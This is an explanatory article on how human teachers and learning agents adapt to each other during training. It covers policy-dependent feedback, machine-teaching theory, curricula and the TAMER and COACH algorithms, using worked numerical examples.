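# Co-adaptation between human teachers and learning agents during training

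## What it means for teacher and learner to adapt to each other

Co-adaptation, in the training of machines, is a process in which a human teacher and a learning agent each change in response to the other. The agent is a program that chooses actions, such as a robot controller or a language model. The teacher is the person who supplies feedback, examples or tasks to produce some target behaviour, though in many experiments a second program stands in for the person. The agent learns from what the teacher supplies, and people revise their standards, feedback and lesson plans when they see what the agent does, so changes in one lead to further changes in the other. Most research on the subject comes from interactive reinforcement learning, in which a person watches an agent act and gives it reward, punishment or advice as it goes.

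Suppose a person is training a virtual dog to cross a garden to its bowl quickly, without treading on the flowers. On the first day the dog runs through the flowerbed nearly every time, so when it happens to take a long loop around the bed, the teacher rewards it. By the third day the dog usually takes a short path that avoids the flowers, so when it makes the same long loop again, the teacher scolds it. The teacher's goal is the same on both days, but they judge the loop against what the dog usually does, which has improved. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) found that real people training a virtual dog behaved this way.

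### The loop, and what a teacher can change in it

Training is a loop. The learner acts, and the teacher, who sees the action but not the program behind it, forms a belief about what the learner can now do. The teacher responds based on that belief, and the learner updates its behaviour from the response and acts again.

A teacher's belief about whether a robot is learning can be wrong. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) compared how often the robot's model updated with how often it appeared to update across 20 studies of robot teaching. In three of the studies, the robot learned nothing from the interaction, but its scripted gestures, gaze and responsiveness still led teachers to modify their demonstrations, exaggerate their movements and adjust their timing. Teachers can also make the opposite error, because a robot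 that updates at every step can look inert until the change is large enough to see. The analysis is preliminary and covers papers from a single reference list, but it shows that teachers can adapt even when the robot is not learning.

A teacher can change four things: the feedback (its sign, size and frequency), the standard for what counts as good enough, the examples to demonstrate, and the order of the tasks, which researchers call the curriculum. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) looked for these choices in people who had no interface to constrain them. They showed 34 participants videos of two simulated robots early, midway and late in learning, one cleaning a room and the other pushing a box of medicine across a table, and asked the participants how they would help. The 204 answers included praise, corrections, demonstrations, easier rooms with fewer vases,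 and deliberately doing nothing. Some participants judged the robot against its own past and others against what the task demanded, the same difference in standard that determines whether the dog's loop is a success or a failure. In a few answers, participants went beyond the four changes and wanted to fit a new sensor or rewrite the learning algorithm.

None of these participants taught anything, so their answers show only how they were inclined to teach. Hilpert and colleagues chose this design because they suspect that people in live sessions change their signals to compensate for a robot's quirks, which hides how they would prefer to teach. As a result, the study cannot show how a teacher's choices change once the robot starts to react to them.

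### The garden in symbols

The garden example illustrates the basic terms of reinforcement learning. A state is the dog's situation, which here is the grid cell it stands in. An action is a step to a neighbouring cell. A policy, written π, is the dog's rule for choosing actions, and it gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward is a number attached to each step. In this example, every step has a reward of −1, with a further −8 for stepping on a flower cell and +10 for reaching the bowl.

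The bowl is two cells ahead of the start. The flowerbed covers the cell between them and the cell to its left. Going straight ahead takes two steps and flattens one flower cell, for a total of 10 − 2 − 8 = 0. Going around the flowers takes six steps on the left, for a total of 4, or four steps on the right, for a total of 6.

Those totals are Q-values. Q(s,a) is the total reward the learner can expect from taking action a in state s and following its policy from then on. Most work discounts later rewards by a factor γ. In the garden example, rewards are not discounted and the dog always finishes a route it starts. V(s) is the average of the Q-values in a state, weighted by how often the learner picks each action, so it is the reward the dog can expect from that state given its current habits. The advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), is how much better an action is than the learner's average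 behaviour in that state. If the dog goes straight ahead 90% of the time on day one and right 90% of the time on day three, V at the start rises from 0.5 to 5.6.

| First step | Q | Chance, day one | Advantage, day one | Chance, day three | Advantage, day three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead, through the flowers | 0 | 90% | −0.5 | 5% | −5.6 |
| Left, the long loop | 4 | 5% | +3.5 | 5% | −1.6 |
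| Right, the clean path | 6 | 5% | +5.5 | 90% | +0.4 |

A teacher who scores each step by its advantage therefore praises the loop on day one and scolds it on day three, even though the values in the Q column do not change. Praise for the best path also shrinks, from 5.5 to 0.4, because the learner now usually takes it. Such feedback is policy-dependent, meaning that it varies with the learner's current behavior as well as with the action. MacGlashan and colleagues proposed the advantage as a model of how people give feedback.

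The learner's side of the loop is often a gradient step. The dog's policy rests on adjustable numbers θ, here one preference score for each first step, which a formula turns into probabilities. After an action that earns feedback f, the learner shifts θ in the direction that makes the action more likely, in proportion to f:

Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a)

where α sets the size of the step and ∇π(s,a) is the direction in θ that raises the action's probability fastest. Negative feedback reverses the shift. With α = 0.1 and the usual exponential (softmax) formula for the probabilities, the praise on day one lifts the chance of the loop from 5% to about 9%. The scolding on day three cuts it from 5% to just under 4%.

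Nobody can score every step of a large system by hand, so a common alternative is to show the teacher two recorded walks and ask which is better. A reward model is fitted to many such judgements and assigns each walk a number, which training then maximises in place of the teacher's live reaction. In the standard version, the gap between two numbers determines the predicted odds that the teacher prefers one walk to the other. If the clean path scores 6 and the other path scores 4, the predicted chance that the teacher prefers the clean path is about 88%. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is training against a reward model built from people's ratings or comparisons. With language models, the teacher judges written answers instead of walks. Comparing two walks requires no baseline, so the teacher has no reason to reverse a judgement just because the dog has improved. However,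 the reward model reflects the teacher's standard at the time of the judgements, and if that standard changes, someone has to gather new judgements and refit the model.

### Why proofs assume a stationary teacher

A stationary teacher responds to a given behaviour in the same way throughout training. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that if the teacher also means the learner to maximise that response, the response can serve as an ordinary reward function, so the standard algorithms and their convergence guarantees apply. These guarantees are proofs that the learner's updates settle, and where. Each update moves an estimate part of the way towards a target, and the proofs rely on errors averaging out over repeated updates because the target stays the same. Formally, the next state and the reward must depend only on the current state and action.

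This condition no longer holds when a second party is also learning. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a survey of systems in which several agents learn at once, notes that an agent that ignores the others' learning may fail to converge, except in some special settings. It adds that such agents sometimes perform well enough in practice, even without a proof that they converge.

In the garden, a teacher who adapts can make a learner relapse. Suppose a simpler dog remembers the latest score for each first step and mostly picks the highest. It tries the loop and stores 3.5, then tries the clean path, stores 5.5, and sticks with it. The teacher then praises the dog less, as teachers do when a learner is doing well. Once the clean path's score drops below 3.5, the dog goes back to the loop. The relapse is short because a scolding soon replaces the old 3.5, but it would not have happened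 if the teacher's scores had stayed the same.

Some evidence from human trainers suggests that agents learn less well when a teacher's feedback changes over time. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes an experiment by Pilarski and colleagues in which the trainer's approval counted as a reward of +0.5 and disapproval as −0.5. The algorithm learned useful policies when the feedback was consistent and worse ones as it became less so. However, inconsistency is only a rough measure of change over time. A teacher who errs at random around an unchanging average gives noisy but stationary feedback, which standard methods can handle.

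Work on reward shaping, which adds a helper signal to an existing task reward, makes the limits of the theory more exact. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews the classical guarantee that a signal of the form F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) leaves the best policies unchanged, because the bonuses cancel along any route. Here s′ is the state that follows s, and Φ rates how promising a state is. The original proof requires a fixed Φ. Devlin and Kudenko extended it in 2012 to a Φ that changes over time, provided that each step uses the rating of s when the learner leaves it and the rating of s′ when the learner arrives. If Φ depends on the learner's own policy, however, the guarantee no longer carries over to the original task. It would apply, at best, to an enlarged problem whose state includes the learner's internal parameters. A teacher who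 responds to the learner's progress creates this same dependence, and often there is no separate task reward.

### Three kinds of moving teacher

"Non-stationary" covers teachers who differ in ways that matter for the proofs.

A policy-tracking teacher responds by a fixed rule, f(s,a,π), that takes the learner's current policy as an input. The advantage teacher in the garden is one example. If the dog went back to behaving as it did on day one, this teacher would praise the loop again, because its rule has not changed. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) analyses feedback based on reward, on policy and on advantage. Of the three, only advantage feedback changes as the learner improves. The paper proves convergence for all three after modifying the algorithm.

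A history-dependent teacher's feedback also depends on the past, because people tire, get used to things and remember earlier failures. If the dog went back to behaving as it did on day one, this teacher might barely react. History-dependent and policy-dependent teachers are easy to confuse from outside. MacGlashan and colleagues note that trainers in earlier studies gave less feedback as training went on, and that policy-dependent feedback and fatigue both explain this. A change in the sign of the feedback is better evidence that the teacher is tracking the policy, since fatigue can reduce praise to nothing but would not normally turn it into scolding, except perhaps in an irritable teacher. The distinction is also somewhat artificial, because no teacher can see π directly. Teachers estimate it from the behaviour they have watched, so anyone who tracks the policy relies on some memory and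 lags a little behind the learner.

A goal-changing teacher comes to want the learner to do something different. In the garden example, the Q column itself would change if the teacher watched the loop a few times and decided that the dog would benefit from the longer walk. Hilpert and colleagues saw a hint that people's aims shift late in training from mastering a subtask towards completing the whole task, but they offer this only as a possibility. Such a shift need not be a change of goal, because a teacher with one unchanging aim may plan to set easy targets first and hard ones later.

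Co-adaptation requires the learner's behaviour to affect how the teacher teaches. A dog trainer who raises the standard every Tuesday, whatever the dog has done, is non-stationary but isn't adapting to the dog. The trainer's signal depends only on time, which, according to Bahrpeyma's review of shaping, makes it the easiest kind of changing signal to reconcile with the proofs.

### Does the pair settle, where, and who moved?

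Research on co-adaptation has to answer three separate questions. One is whether the teacher and learner settle into a fixed point, a joint state that neither one's update rule changes. They might instead cycle. For example, a dog improves, so its teacher praises it less, then it gets worse and the teacher praises it more again.

The pair can also converge on behavior the teacher didn't originally want. Suppose the dog gets stuck on the long loop, and the teacher, worn down, comes to regard the loop as fine. The pair has converged, because both have stopped changing. This outcome would count as a success under a convergence proof that doesn't specify what the pair converges to.

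A change in the teacher's scores can come from the learner or the teacher. Say the score for the loop rises from −1.6 on day three to +1 on day five. The dog may have gone back to the flowerbed, lowering V to 3, or the dog may be unchanged and the teacher now rates the loop 2.6 points higher. The scores alone cannot show which happened. A record of the dog's policy would help, because if the policy has not changed then the teacher must have, though it would still not show whether the cause was mood or a new goal. This matters because a learner should treat a correction to one action differently from a change in what the teacher wants. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, call for separating these two cases and for studies that measure change in both teacher and learner.

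### Names for the process

Such studies appear under several names. In *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024) reviewed 77 papers published before January 2024 and counted 26 on "mutual adaptation", 19 on "co-adaptation", 17 on "co-learning", 13 on "mutual learning" and 9 on "co-evolution". The counts add up to 84, so some papers presumably fall under more than one term. They also found that researchers sometimes use "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" interchangeably. In *Becoming Team Members*, van Zoelen, van den Bosch and Neerincx (2021) had proposed separate definitions, in which co-adaptation takes seconds to hours and may not last, co-learning takes hours to weeks, explicitly aims at learning and persists, and co-evolution takes weeks to years. Under these definitions, an afternoon with the dog and a year of repeated RLHF would have different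 names, although the same three questions apply to both.

Most of the 77 papers concern people and machines working side by side, in settings such as rehabilitation, simulated restaurants and search and rescue, and only some of this work involves teaching. The samples are small. Fifteen studies had fewer than ten participants, and 23 had no participant count. Kumar and colleagues classed 69 papers as two-way adaptation, but that was also their main criterion for including a paper. Their tally of adaptation styles adds up to 82 papers, although the rest of the review refers to 77. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a later review of a different set of papers, found genuinely mutual adaptation in only seven works, and almost no work that measured whether the whole human-AI loop improved over time.

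## The theory of teachers who track the learner's progress

Machine teaching is the study of how a teacher who already knows the target should choose data so that a given learner reaches it quickly. It is the simplest case of a teacher who adapts, because the lessons change while the goal is fixed. The teachers in these models are algorithms, usually with far more knowledge of the learner than a person could have. The results therefore show what good teaching could achieve, but provide little evidence of how people teach.

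### The fewest examples that single out a concept

The oldest version of the theory involves no adaptation at all. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, asked how many labelled examples a helpful teacher must show before only one answer remains possible. A concept, in their terms, is a rule that sorts every instance into yes or no, and a concept class is the set of rules under consideration. A teaching sequence for a concept is a list of labelled examples that fits that concept and no other in the class. The teaching dimension of a class C is the length of the shortest teaching sequence for whichever concept c is hardest to teach:

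TD(C) = max over c in C of (length of the shortest teaching sequence for c)

The sequence has to work for any learner that picks a rule consistent with the examples. Without this requirement, teacher and learner could agree on a code in which the choice of the first example names the target, and the measure would become trivial. (Later models let the learner reason about why the teacher chose an example, which is a different matter from a prearranged code.)

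Suppose a learner has to find the point on a line from 0 to 1 where "no" turns into "yes", and the true point is 0.3. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) compares three ways of getting within 0.001 of the boundary. With n random examples, the gaps between neighbours are about 1/n, so the learner needs on the order of 1,000 examples. A learner that chooses its own questions can halve the remaining interval each time and needs about 10. A teacher needs two, a "no" at 0.2995 and a "yes" at 0.3005, because every rule that fits both puts the boundary between them. Moving the pair closer together gives more precision without adding examples. If the line has only finitely many points, two neighbouring points fix the boundary exactly, so the teaching dimension is 2.

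Other simple classes are much harder to teach. In a garden of 100 cells where at most one is off limits, a single example teaches that cell 37 is off limits. Teaching that no cell is off limits takes 100 examples, because any cell not yet shown could be the one that is. Goldman and Kearns prove that a class with this structure has the largest possible teaching dimension, the number of concepts minus one, and that removing the concept that no cell is off limits reduces it to 1.

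The best lesson also depends on how the learner learns. Suppose the target is the line y = 2x. A learner that fits lines by ordinary least squares recovers it from the single point (1, 2). Ridge regression, a common variant that penalises steep slopes, would give a slope of 1.33 from the same point with a penalty weight of 0.5. Zhu and colleagues show that a teacher who knows the penalty can compensate by shifting the label. In this case the teacher would show the point (1, 3), and the learner would arrive at a slope of 2. That label is false by the teacher's own standard, and someone who saw only the data would conclude that the teacher wanted a slope of 3. The teacher's data can therefore be a poor record of the teacher's goal, even when that goal has never changed. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) uses this kind of knowledge to work out teaching dimensions for ridge regression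 and two other standard methods.

### Choosing each example from where the learner stands

Many learners adjust themselves a little after each example instead of digesting a whole set at once. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Iterative Machine Teaching*, gave the teacher a full view of such a learner. The learner holds a list of weights w and the target is another list, w*. After each example the learner takes a gradient step, w′ = w − α·g, where g is the direction in which its error on that example grows fastest and α again sets the size of the step. The teacher picks the example that will leave w′ as close to w* as possible. Expanding the squared distance gives

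‖w′ − w*‖² = ‖w − w*‖² + α²·T₁ − 2α·T₂

with T₁ = ‖g‖² and T₂ = ⟨w − w*, g⟩. Liu and colleagues call T₁ the difficulty of the example, because it grows with how wrong the learner currently is about it. T₂ is its usefulness, which measures how well the correction lines up with the learner's remaining error. The teacher wants T₂ large and T₁ small.

Suppose the learner predicts how much the teacher will like a garden path from two features of the path. Its weight on the first feature is 3 too high and its weight on the second is 4 too high, so its squared distance from the target weights is 3² + 4² = 25. The step size is 0.5, the learner's loss is half its squared error, and the teacher always gives the true answer.

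| Features of the example | Difficulty T₁ | Usefulness T₂ | Squared distance after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 9 | 9 | 18.25 |
| (0, 1) | 16 | 16 | 13 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 25 | 25 | 6.25 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| (1.2, 1.6) | 400 | 100 | 25 |

The example (0.6, 0.8) points straight along the learner's error and halves the distance, from 5 to 2.5. With (0.8, −0.6), the two errors cancel, so the learner already gives the right answer and learns nothing. The example (1.2, 1.6) also has the best direction but is twice as long as the first, so the learner overshoots to a point equally far away on the other side, a risk that the difficulty term captures.

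If the teacher can always find an example as good as (0.6, 0.8), ten such examples cut the learner's distance from the target about a thousandfold. In the general theorem, the teacher likewise needs on the order of log(1/ε) examples to bring the learner within ε of the target. *Iterative Classroom Teaching* (Yeo, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2018) gives the number for randomly chosen examples as order 1/ε.

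The theorem rests on strong assumptions. The learner is a linear model with a suitable convex loss. The teacher knows the loss, the step size, the features and the current weights, and can compose any example up to a certain size. The theorem also holds for a fixed pool of examples if the teacher can rescale them and the pool covers enough directions. Most of the paper's experiments used a pool without rescaling, which the theorem does not cover, though the teacher still sped up learning. Choosing the best next step also does not guarantee the best sequence. Liu and colleagues prove that their teacher never does worse than random selection, but only if a further condition holds, roughly that a learner closer to the target always has less left to learn after its best next example. With deep networks, the teacher cannot be given the target weights. *Iterative Teaching by Data Hallucination*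 (2022) treats finding a substitute for the distance to those weights as a central problem in teaching such learners.

In the terms of the previous section, this is a policy-tracking teacher. Unlike the advantage teacher in the garden, it never changes its evaluation of a given path, only which path it discusses. That is why the proofs can cover where the learner ends up as well as how fast it gets there.

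### When watching the learner helps

Chen, Singla and colleagues (2018) point out in *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching* that the learner's update in this model is deterministic, so a teacher who knows the starting weights and the update rule can compute all the lessons in advance. Observing the learner would not add to the teacher's advantage over random examples, which comes from knowing the target and the learner.

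Chen and colleagues looked for learners that need fewer examples when the teacher observes their progress. Their learners act on one rule at a time and, when an example contradicts it, switch to another that fits every example so far. If the learner's preference among the remaining rules does not depend on its current rule, an adaptive teacher needs exactly as many examples as one who plans them all beforehand. Adapting can reduce the number only if the learner's preferences are local, meaning that they depend on its current rule, and include ties, so that the teacher cannot predict which rule comes next.

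Their main example is a learner that marks out one or two rectangles on a grid and prefers small edits to its current drawing. When the learner starts with two rectangles and the target is one, a teacher who plans in advance may have to show a "no" for every cell in the initial drawing to make the learner drop the extra rectangle. An adaptive teacher sees what remains of the drawing after each example and chooses the next example from it. The ratio of the number of examples the first teacher needs to the number the second needs grows at least as fast as n/log n, where n is the number of cells in the initial drawing. Ignoring constants, that is about tenfold for 64 cells.

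People showed this preference for small edits when Chen and colleagues had 215 participants redraw rectangles as the evidence changed. Participants tended to keep the same number of rectangles and move them as little as possible, although an interface with draggable edges may have encouraged this. In a second study, with 200 people, an adaptive teaching algorithm needed fewer examples than random selection or a greedy method that ignored the learner's current drawing. The gain was large when people had to go from two rectangles to one, but the greedy method did nearly as well whenever the target had two. The adaptive algorithm also had a better model of how people revise their drawings, so the study does not isolate the benefit of tracking the learner's current drawing.

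### When the teacher cannot see inside the learner

Human teachers cannot read a learner's weights. *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2018) removes the teacher's access to the weights and also lets the teacher and learner represent the same example with different features. The teacher asks the learner for predictions on a few questions, uses the answers to reconstruct an equivalent learner in its own features, and chooses the next example to suit that reconstruction.

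The number of questions the teacher must ask depends on how much each answer reveals. If the learner reports a numerical score or a probability, the teacher can recover its state exactly with d well-chosen questions, where d is the number of features in the teacher's description. For a learner with two weights, the teacher needs two questions. If the learner answers only yes or no, the teacher needs on the order of d² questions, multiplied by a factor that grows slowly with the required precision, and gets only an approximation. The teacher must also know the overall size of the weights, because doubling all of them changes no yes-or-no answer.

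With these exams, the number of lessons can stay at order log(1/ε). If the teacher gives fewer exams and accepts rougher estimates, the guaranteed rate is only that of ordinary random training. If the teacher gets yes-or-no answers and can only rescale examples from a fixed pool, the fast rate is no longer guaranteed, and the paper leaves that case open. Despite the paper's title, the learner is not a complete black box, because the teacher still knows its loss function and update rule.

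When converting between the teacher's and the learner's descriptions of an example preserves lengths and angles, one exam at the start is enough, since the teacher can simulate everything that follows. One exam is no longer enough if the learner forgets. Liu and colleagues model forgetting as a random disturbance after each update, and show that a teacher who knows only the starting state loses the fast rate, but can recover it by continuing to set exams. As with ties in the rectangle task, observing the learner becomes valuable when the teacher cannot predict what it will do.

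In *Teaching a black-box learner*, Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues (2019) study a teacher that does not know which rules the learner can consider. They prove that without interacting with the learner, such a teacher can do no better than showing random examples. With interaction, it can efficiently find a teaching set that is provably close to the best one.

Yeo and colleagues study a teacher who gives the same examples to a class of N students that start from different states and learn at different speeds. Teaching each student separately would take on the order of N·log(1/ε) examples, where ε is the target error. A shared sequence takes on the order of min(N, d)·log(1/ε), where d is the number of weights per student, so a class of 30 with two weights each needs about as many examples as two students taught separately. At each step, the teacher finds the direction in which the class as a whole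 is furthest from the target and builds an example along it. The guarantee still holds if the teacher's estimates of the students are slightly wrong, provided the errors are tiny compared with the precision the teacher wants.

Differences in learning speed cause more trouble than differences in starting point, because an example large enough to move a slow student makes a fast one overshoot. Yeo and colleagues' most efficient method for sizing examples is safe when the fastest student learns no more than twice as quickly as the slowest. They suggest splitting a more varied class into groups that meet this condition.

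### Teaching with a wrong model of the learner

A teacher who plans from a mistaken model of the learner can do little or great harm, depending on the mistake. Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, compared errors about what the learner believes at the start with errors about how fast it learns. Their learner keeps a score for every rule and cuts that score by a fixed fraction each time an example contradicts the rule. The teacher chooses all the examples in advance and ends the sequence at the point where its model predicts the learner will succeed.

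Errors about the learner's starting beliefs have a limited effect. If the teacher's estimate of every initial score is within 20% of the truth, the learner's final error is at most 1.5 times the teacher's target. No comparable bound exists for errors about the learning rate. Devidze and colleagues show that a mistake of any size can, on some problems, leave the learner with an error of at least one half, which is no better than guessing, and on others make the teacher use far too many examples.

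Suppose each contradiction halves a rule's score, and a teacher wants to reduce the score to about a thousandth of its starting value. This takes ten contradictions. A teacher who thinks each one removes 90% of the score will stop after three, when an eighth of it remains. A teacher who thinks each one removes only 10% will continue for 66. Simulations on a task of telling moths from butterflies showed the same pattern. Learners had high final error when the teacher overestimated the effect of each contradiction, and lessons ran too long when the teacher underestimated it.

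Devidze and colleagues found that most of the damage came from stopping at the wrong time rather than from the choice of examples. They suggest that the teacher measure the learner's real progress during the lesson to decide when to stop. This is a modest form of tracking, since the teacher only needs to check whether the learner has reached the goal. A person watching one of the robots described earlier, whose gestures suggested learning that never took place, would be prone to overestimate its progress and end the lesson too soon.

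### Choosing tasks instead of examples

In reinforcement learning the teacher often chooses a whole task, such as a garden with fewer flowerbeds, and lets the learner practise. An automatic curriculum is an algorithm that makes this choice from the learner's past results. One rule is to pick the task on which the learner is improving fastest. Another is to pick tasks of intermediate difficulty. Researchers trace this idea to the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development", the range of problems just beyond what a student can already do.

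A small calculation shows why the two rules often agree. Suppose the learner succeeds at a task with probability p, receives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and takes the gradient step from the previous section. Each success raises its preference for the successful action by α(1 − p), so the average step is α·p(1 − p). This is largest at p = 50%, where it equals 0.25α. At 5% or 95% it is below 0.05α, because the learner has either few successes to learn from or little left to change. The rules disagree when luck decides the outcome. If a task amounts to a coin toss, the success rate stays at 50% however long the learner trains, and a teacher who looks only at that rate would keep assigning the task.

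Tzannetos, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, derived a rule of the second kind mathematically from two simple learning settings and adapted it for deep networks. In their experiments across various domains, it trained agents faster than existing curriculum methods. These derivations play the same role as the expansion into difficulty and usefulness, but the teacher has less information, because a success rate describes the learner much more crudely than a list of weights does. *Training Reinforcement Learning Agents and Humans With Difficulty-Conditioned Generators* (2023) criticises most automatic curricula for relying on stand-ins, such as the gap between two agents' scores, instead of measuring the difficulty of the task or the ability of the student. It favours PERM, which infers both from the student's results. PERM had trained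 software agents successfully but had yet to work as well with people.

Order matters for examples and demonstrations too. The best pair of examples for teaching the threshold sits right beside the boundary, where cases are hardest, but learners that update step by step often do better with easy examples first. Zhu and colleagues note that perceptrons, a classic family of such learners, have much better speed guarantees when examples far from the boundary come first. Liu and colleagues' 2017 teacher also began with clearly written digits and moved on to ambiguous ones, although nobody had programmed it to do so. Early in training the corrections are large, so overshooting is the main danger and easy examples are safest. Near the target the corrections shrink, and an example's usefulness matters more than the risk of overshooting. A teacher can order demonstrations by the same reasoning, since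 a demonstration, such as a complete walk through the garden, is a longer example. How people order their lessons is a separate, empirical question.

### A simulated class that asks questions

In all of this work, the learner only responds to the teacher. *A Computational Model of Teacher-Student Co-Adaptation* (Balzan, Santos and colleagues, 2025; since revised) lets simulated students ask questions as well. In a task resembling the game "Guess Who?", a teacher helps students identify a target described by 15 yes-or-no features, out of about 145 candidates. There are three types of student, each unable to observe five of the features, and three groups of 30 students, each dominated by one type. The teacher does not know which features each student can observe. After it announces a feature, one randomly chosen student tells it whether they could observe that feature.

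The study compares five modes of interaction. In active learning, the students ask and the teacher only answers. In active teaching, the teacher announces whichever feature it expects to be most informative. Turn-based interaction combines the two, letting the students ask when an announcement fails. In adaptive teaching, the teacher also keeps a running estimate of which features each group of students can see. Full co-adaptation adds student questions to adaptive teaching. Balzan and colleagues ran 100 simulations, each using the same targets and students for every mode. The table shows the results after the teacher had taught 40 targets. It includes three controls in which the teacher keeps announcing features and the students ask nothing.

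| Mode | Students who identified the target | Groups in which everyone did | Mean steps in those groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | 100% | 300 of 300 | 10.07 |
| Active teaching | 80.72% | 72 of 300 | 8.57 |
| Turn-based | 100% | 300 of 300 | 9.72 |
| Adaptive teaching | 90.96% | 40 of 300 | 6.10 |
| Full co-adaptation | 100% | 300 of 300 | 9.12 |
| Active teaching, continued | 100% | 300 of 300 | 11.78 |
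| Adaptive teaching, continued | 100% | 300 of 300 | 11.88 |
| All features in a fixed order | 100% | 300 of 300 | 13.69 |

The controls show that everyone can learn without students asking questions, although the first five rows might suggest otherwise. The two teacher-only modes fail because the teacher stops once it estimates that the lesson is over, the same weakness that Devidze and colleagues found. When the teacher continues, every group finishes. This is partly by design, since Balzan and colleagues kept only candidates that every type of student could tell apart, so announcing all 15 features is always enough. Questions shorten the lesson by about 2.7 to 4.6 steps on average compared with the three controls.

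Tracking the group brought a smaller benefit that took time to appear. With no prior experience, full co-adaptation took 10.03 steps, compared with 9.35 for turn-based interaction. It took 8.83 steps after 20 targets and 9.12 after 40. Tracking could also mislead the teacher. As the adaptive teacher without student questions gained experience, the average share of students who succeeded rose from 81% to 91%, but the number of groups in which everyone succeeded fell from 102 to 40. The teacher had learned what the majority could see, and by the end 99% of students of the dominant type identified the target, compared with 14% of the others.

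Balzan and colleagues use "co-adaptation" to mean linked changes in the beliefs of teacher and students. The simulated teacher's estimates of what each group can see build up from one target to the next, while the students' beliefs about the target start afresh each time. The goal stays fixed throughout, and so do the rules for how the teacher picks a feature, how the students pick a question, and how either side hands over the initiative.

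## Convergence proofs when feedback depends on the learner's own behaviour

Unlike the algorithmic teachers of the previous section, people who train an agent with praise and scolding judge the same action differently as the agent improves. The TAMER algorithm treats their feedback as a measurement of the score an action deserves, while the COACH algorithm treats it as a comparison with the learner's current behaviour and has a convergence proof based on that interpretation.

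### TAMER: a score for each action

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". The learner keeps an estimate H(s,a) of the feedback the teacher would give for action a in state s, and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. When feedback f arrives, it moves the estimate part of the way towards it:

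H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α·[f − H(s,a)]

A TAMER agent doesn't add up future feedback, because Knox and Stone assume the teacher has already considered an action's long-term effects. It also ignores silence, since a silent teacher may be distracted or may have left satisfied. Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared 66 lines on average. The other learning methods in the comparison cleared five or fewer at that stage, although some cleared thousands after more than a thousand games.

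Knox and Stone suspected that teachers would raise their standards as the agent improved, so they chose a regression method that keeps adjusting to new feedback. Adjusting alone doesn't solve the problem. The simple dog, in effect a TAMER learner with α = 1, went back to the long loop when praise for the clean path shrank.

### COACH: feedback as an advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues developed COACH ("Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans") after their experiment with the virtual dog. In a standard actor-critic learner, the actor holds the policy and the critic estimates how much better each step went than expected. With accurate value estimates, the critic's signal equals the advantage on average. If human feedback resembles the advantage too, a person can take the critic's place. The basic update is the gradient step from the first section:

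Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a)

The proof requires that, averaged over the occasions when the learner takes action a in state s,

E[f] = Q(s,a) − v(s)

Here Q is the action's value under the learner's current policy, and the baseline v(s) can be any number that doesn't depend on the action. Setting v(s) = V(s) gives the advantage.

The proof starts from the total discounted reward ρ that the learner can expect from its starting state. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning With Function Approximation*, showed that its gradient is

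∇ρ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(s,a) · Q(s,a)

where d(s) measures how often the policy visits state s, giving less weight to later visits. Both d and Q change as the learner changes, but the formula contains no derivative of either. The teacher therefore only has to judge the policy as it is now.

Multiplying and dividing each term by π(s,a) turns the inner sum into an average of Q·∇π/π over the actions the learner actually takes, so the learner can estimate the gradient from experience. Subtracting the baseline changes that average by

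v(s) · Σₐ π(s,a) · ∇π(s,a)/π(s,a) = v(s) · ∇ Σₐ π(s,a) = v(s) · ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always sum to 1. The average COACH update is therefore α∇ρ. The teacher's scores change throughout training, but they all describe the slope of the same hill. If ρ is smooth, the noise is limited and the step sizes shrink suitably, standard results show that the slope under the learner goes to zero.

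That point is normally a local optimum, where no small change to the policy would improve it, though a very different policy might be better. The slope is also zero at a saddle point, where some directions lead up and others down.

### Three actions worth 0, 5 and 10

The first version of the COACH paper uses an example with three actions to explain why the advantage resembles the way people train. Suppose the actions are worth 0, 5 and 10, and the learner almost always takes the same one. The state's value, V, is then close to the value of that action.

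| Learner's usual action | Feedback for the worst | Feedback for the middle | Feedback for the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst (V ≈ 0) | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| Middle (V ≈ 5) | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Best (V ≈ 10) | −10 | −5 | 0 |

The middle action receives +5 while the learner prefers the worst action and −5 once it prefers the best. Animal trainers use this reward-then-punish pattern to improve behaviour in stages. In the last column, praise for the best action tapers from +10 to 0 as the learner adopts it. The first row shows differential feedback, which scales with the size of the improvement, so the best action receives twice as much as the middle one.

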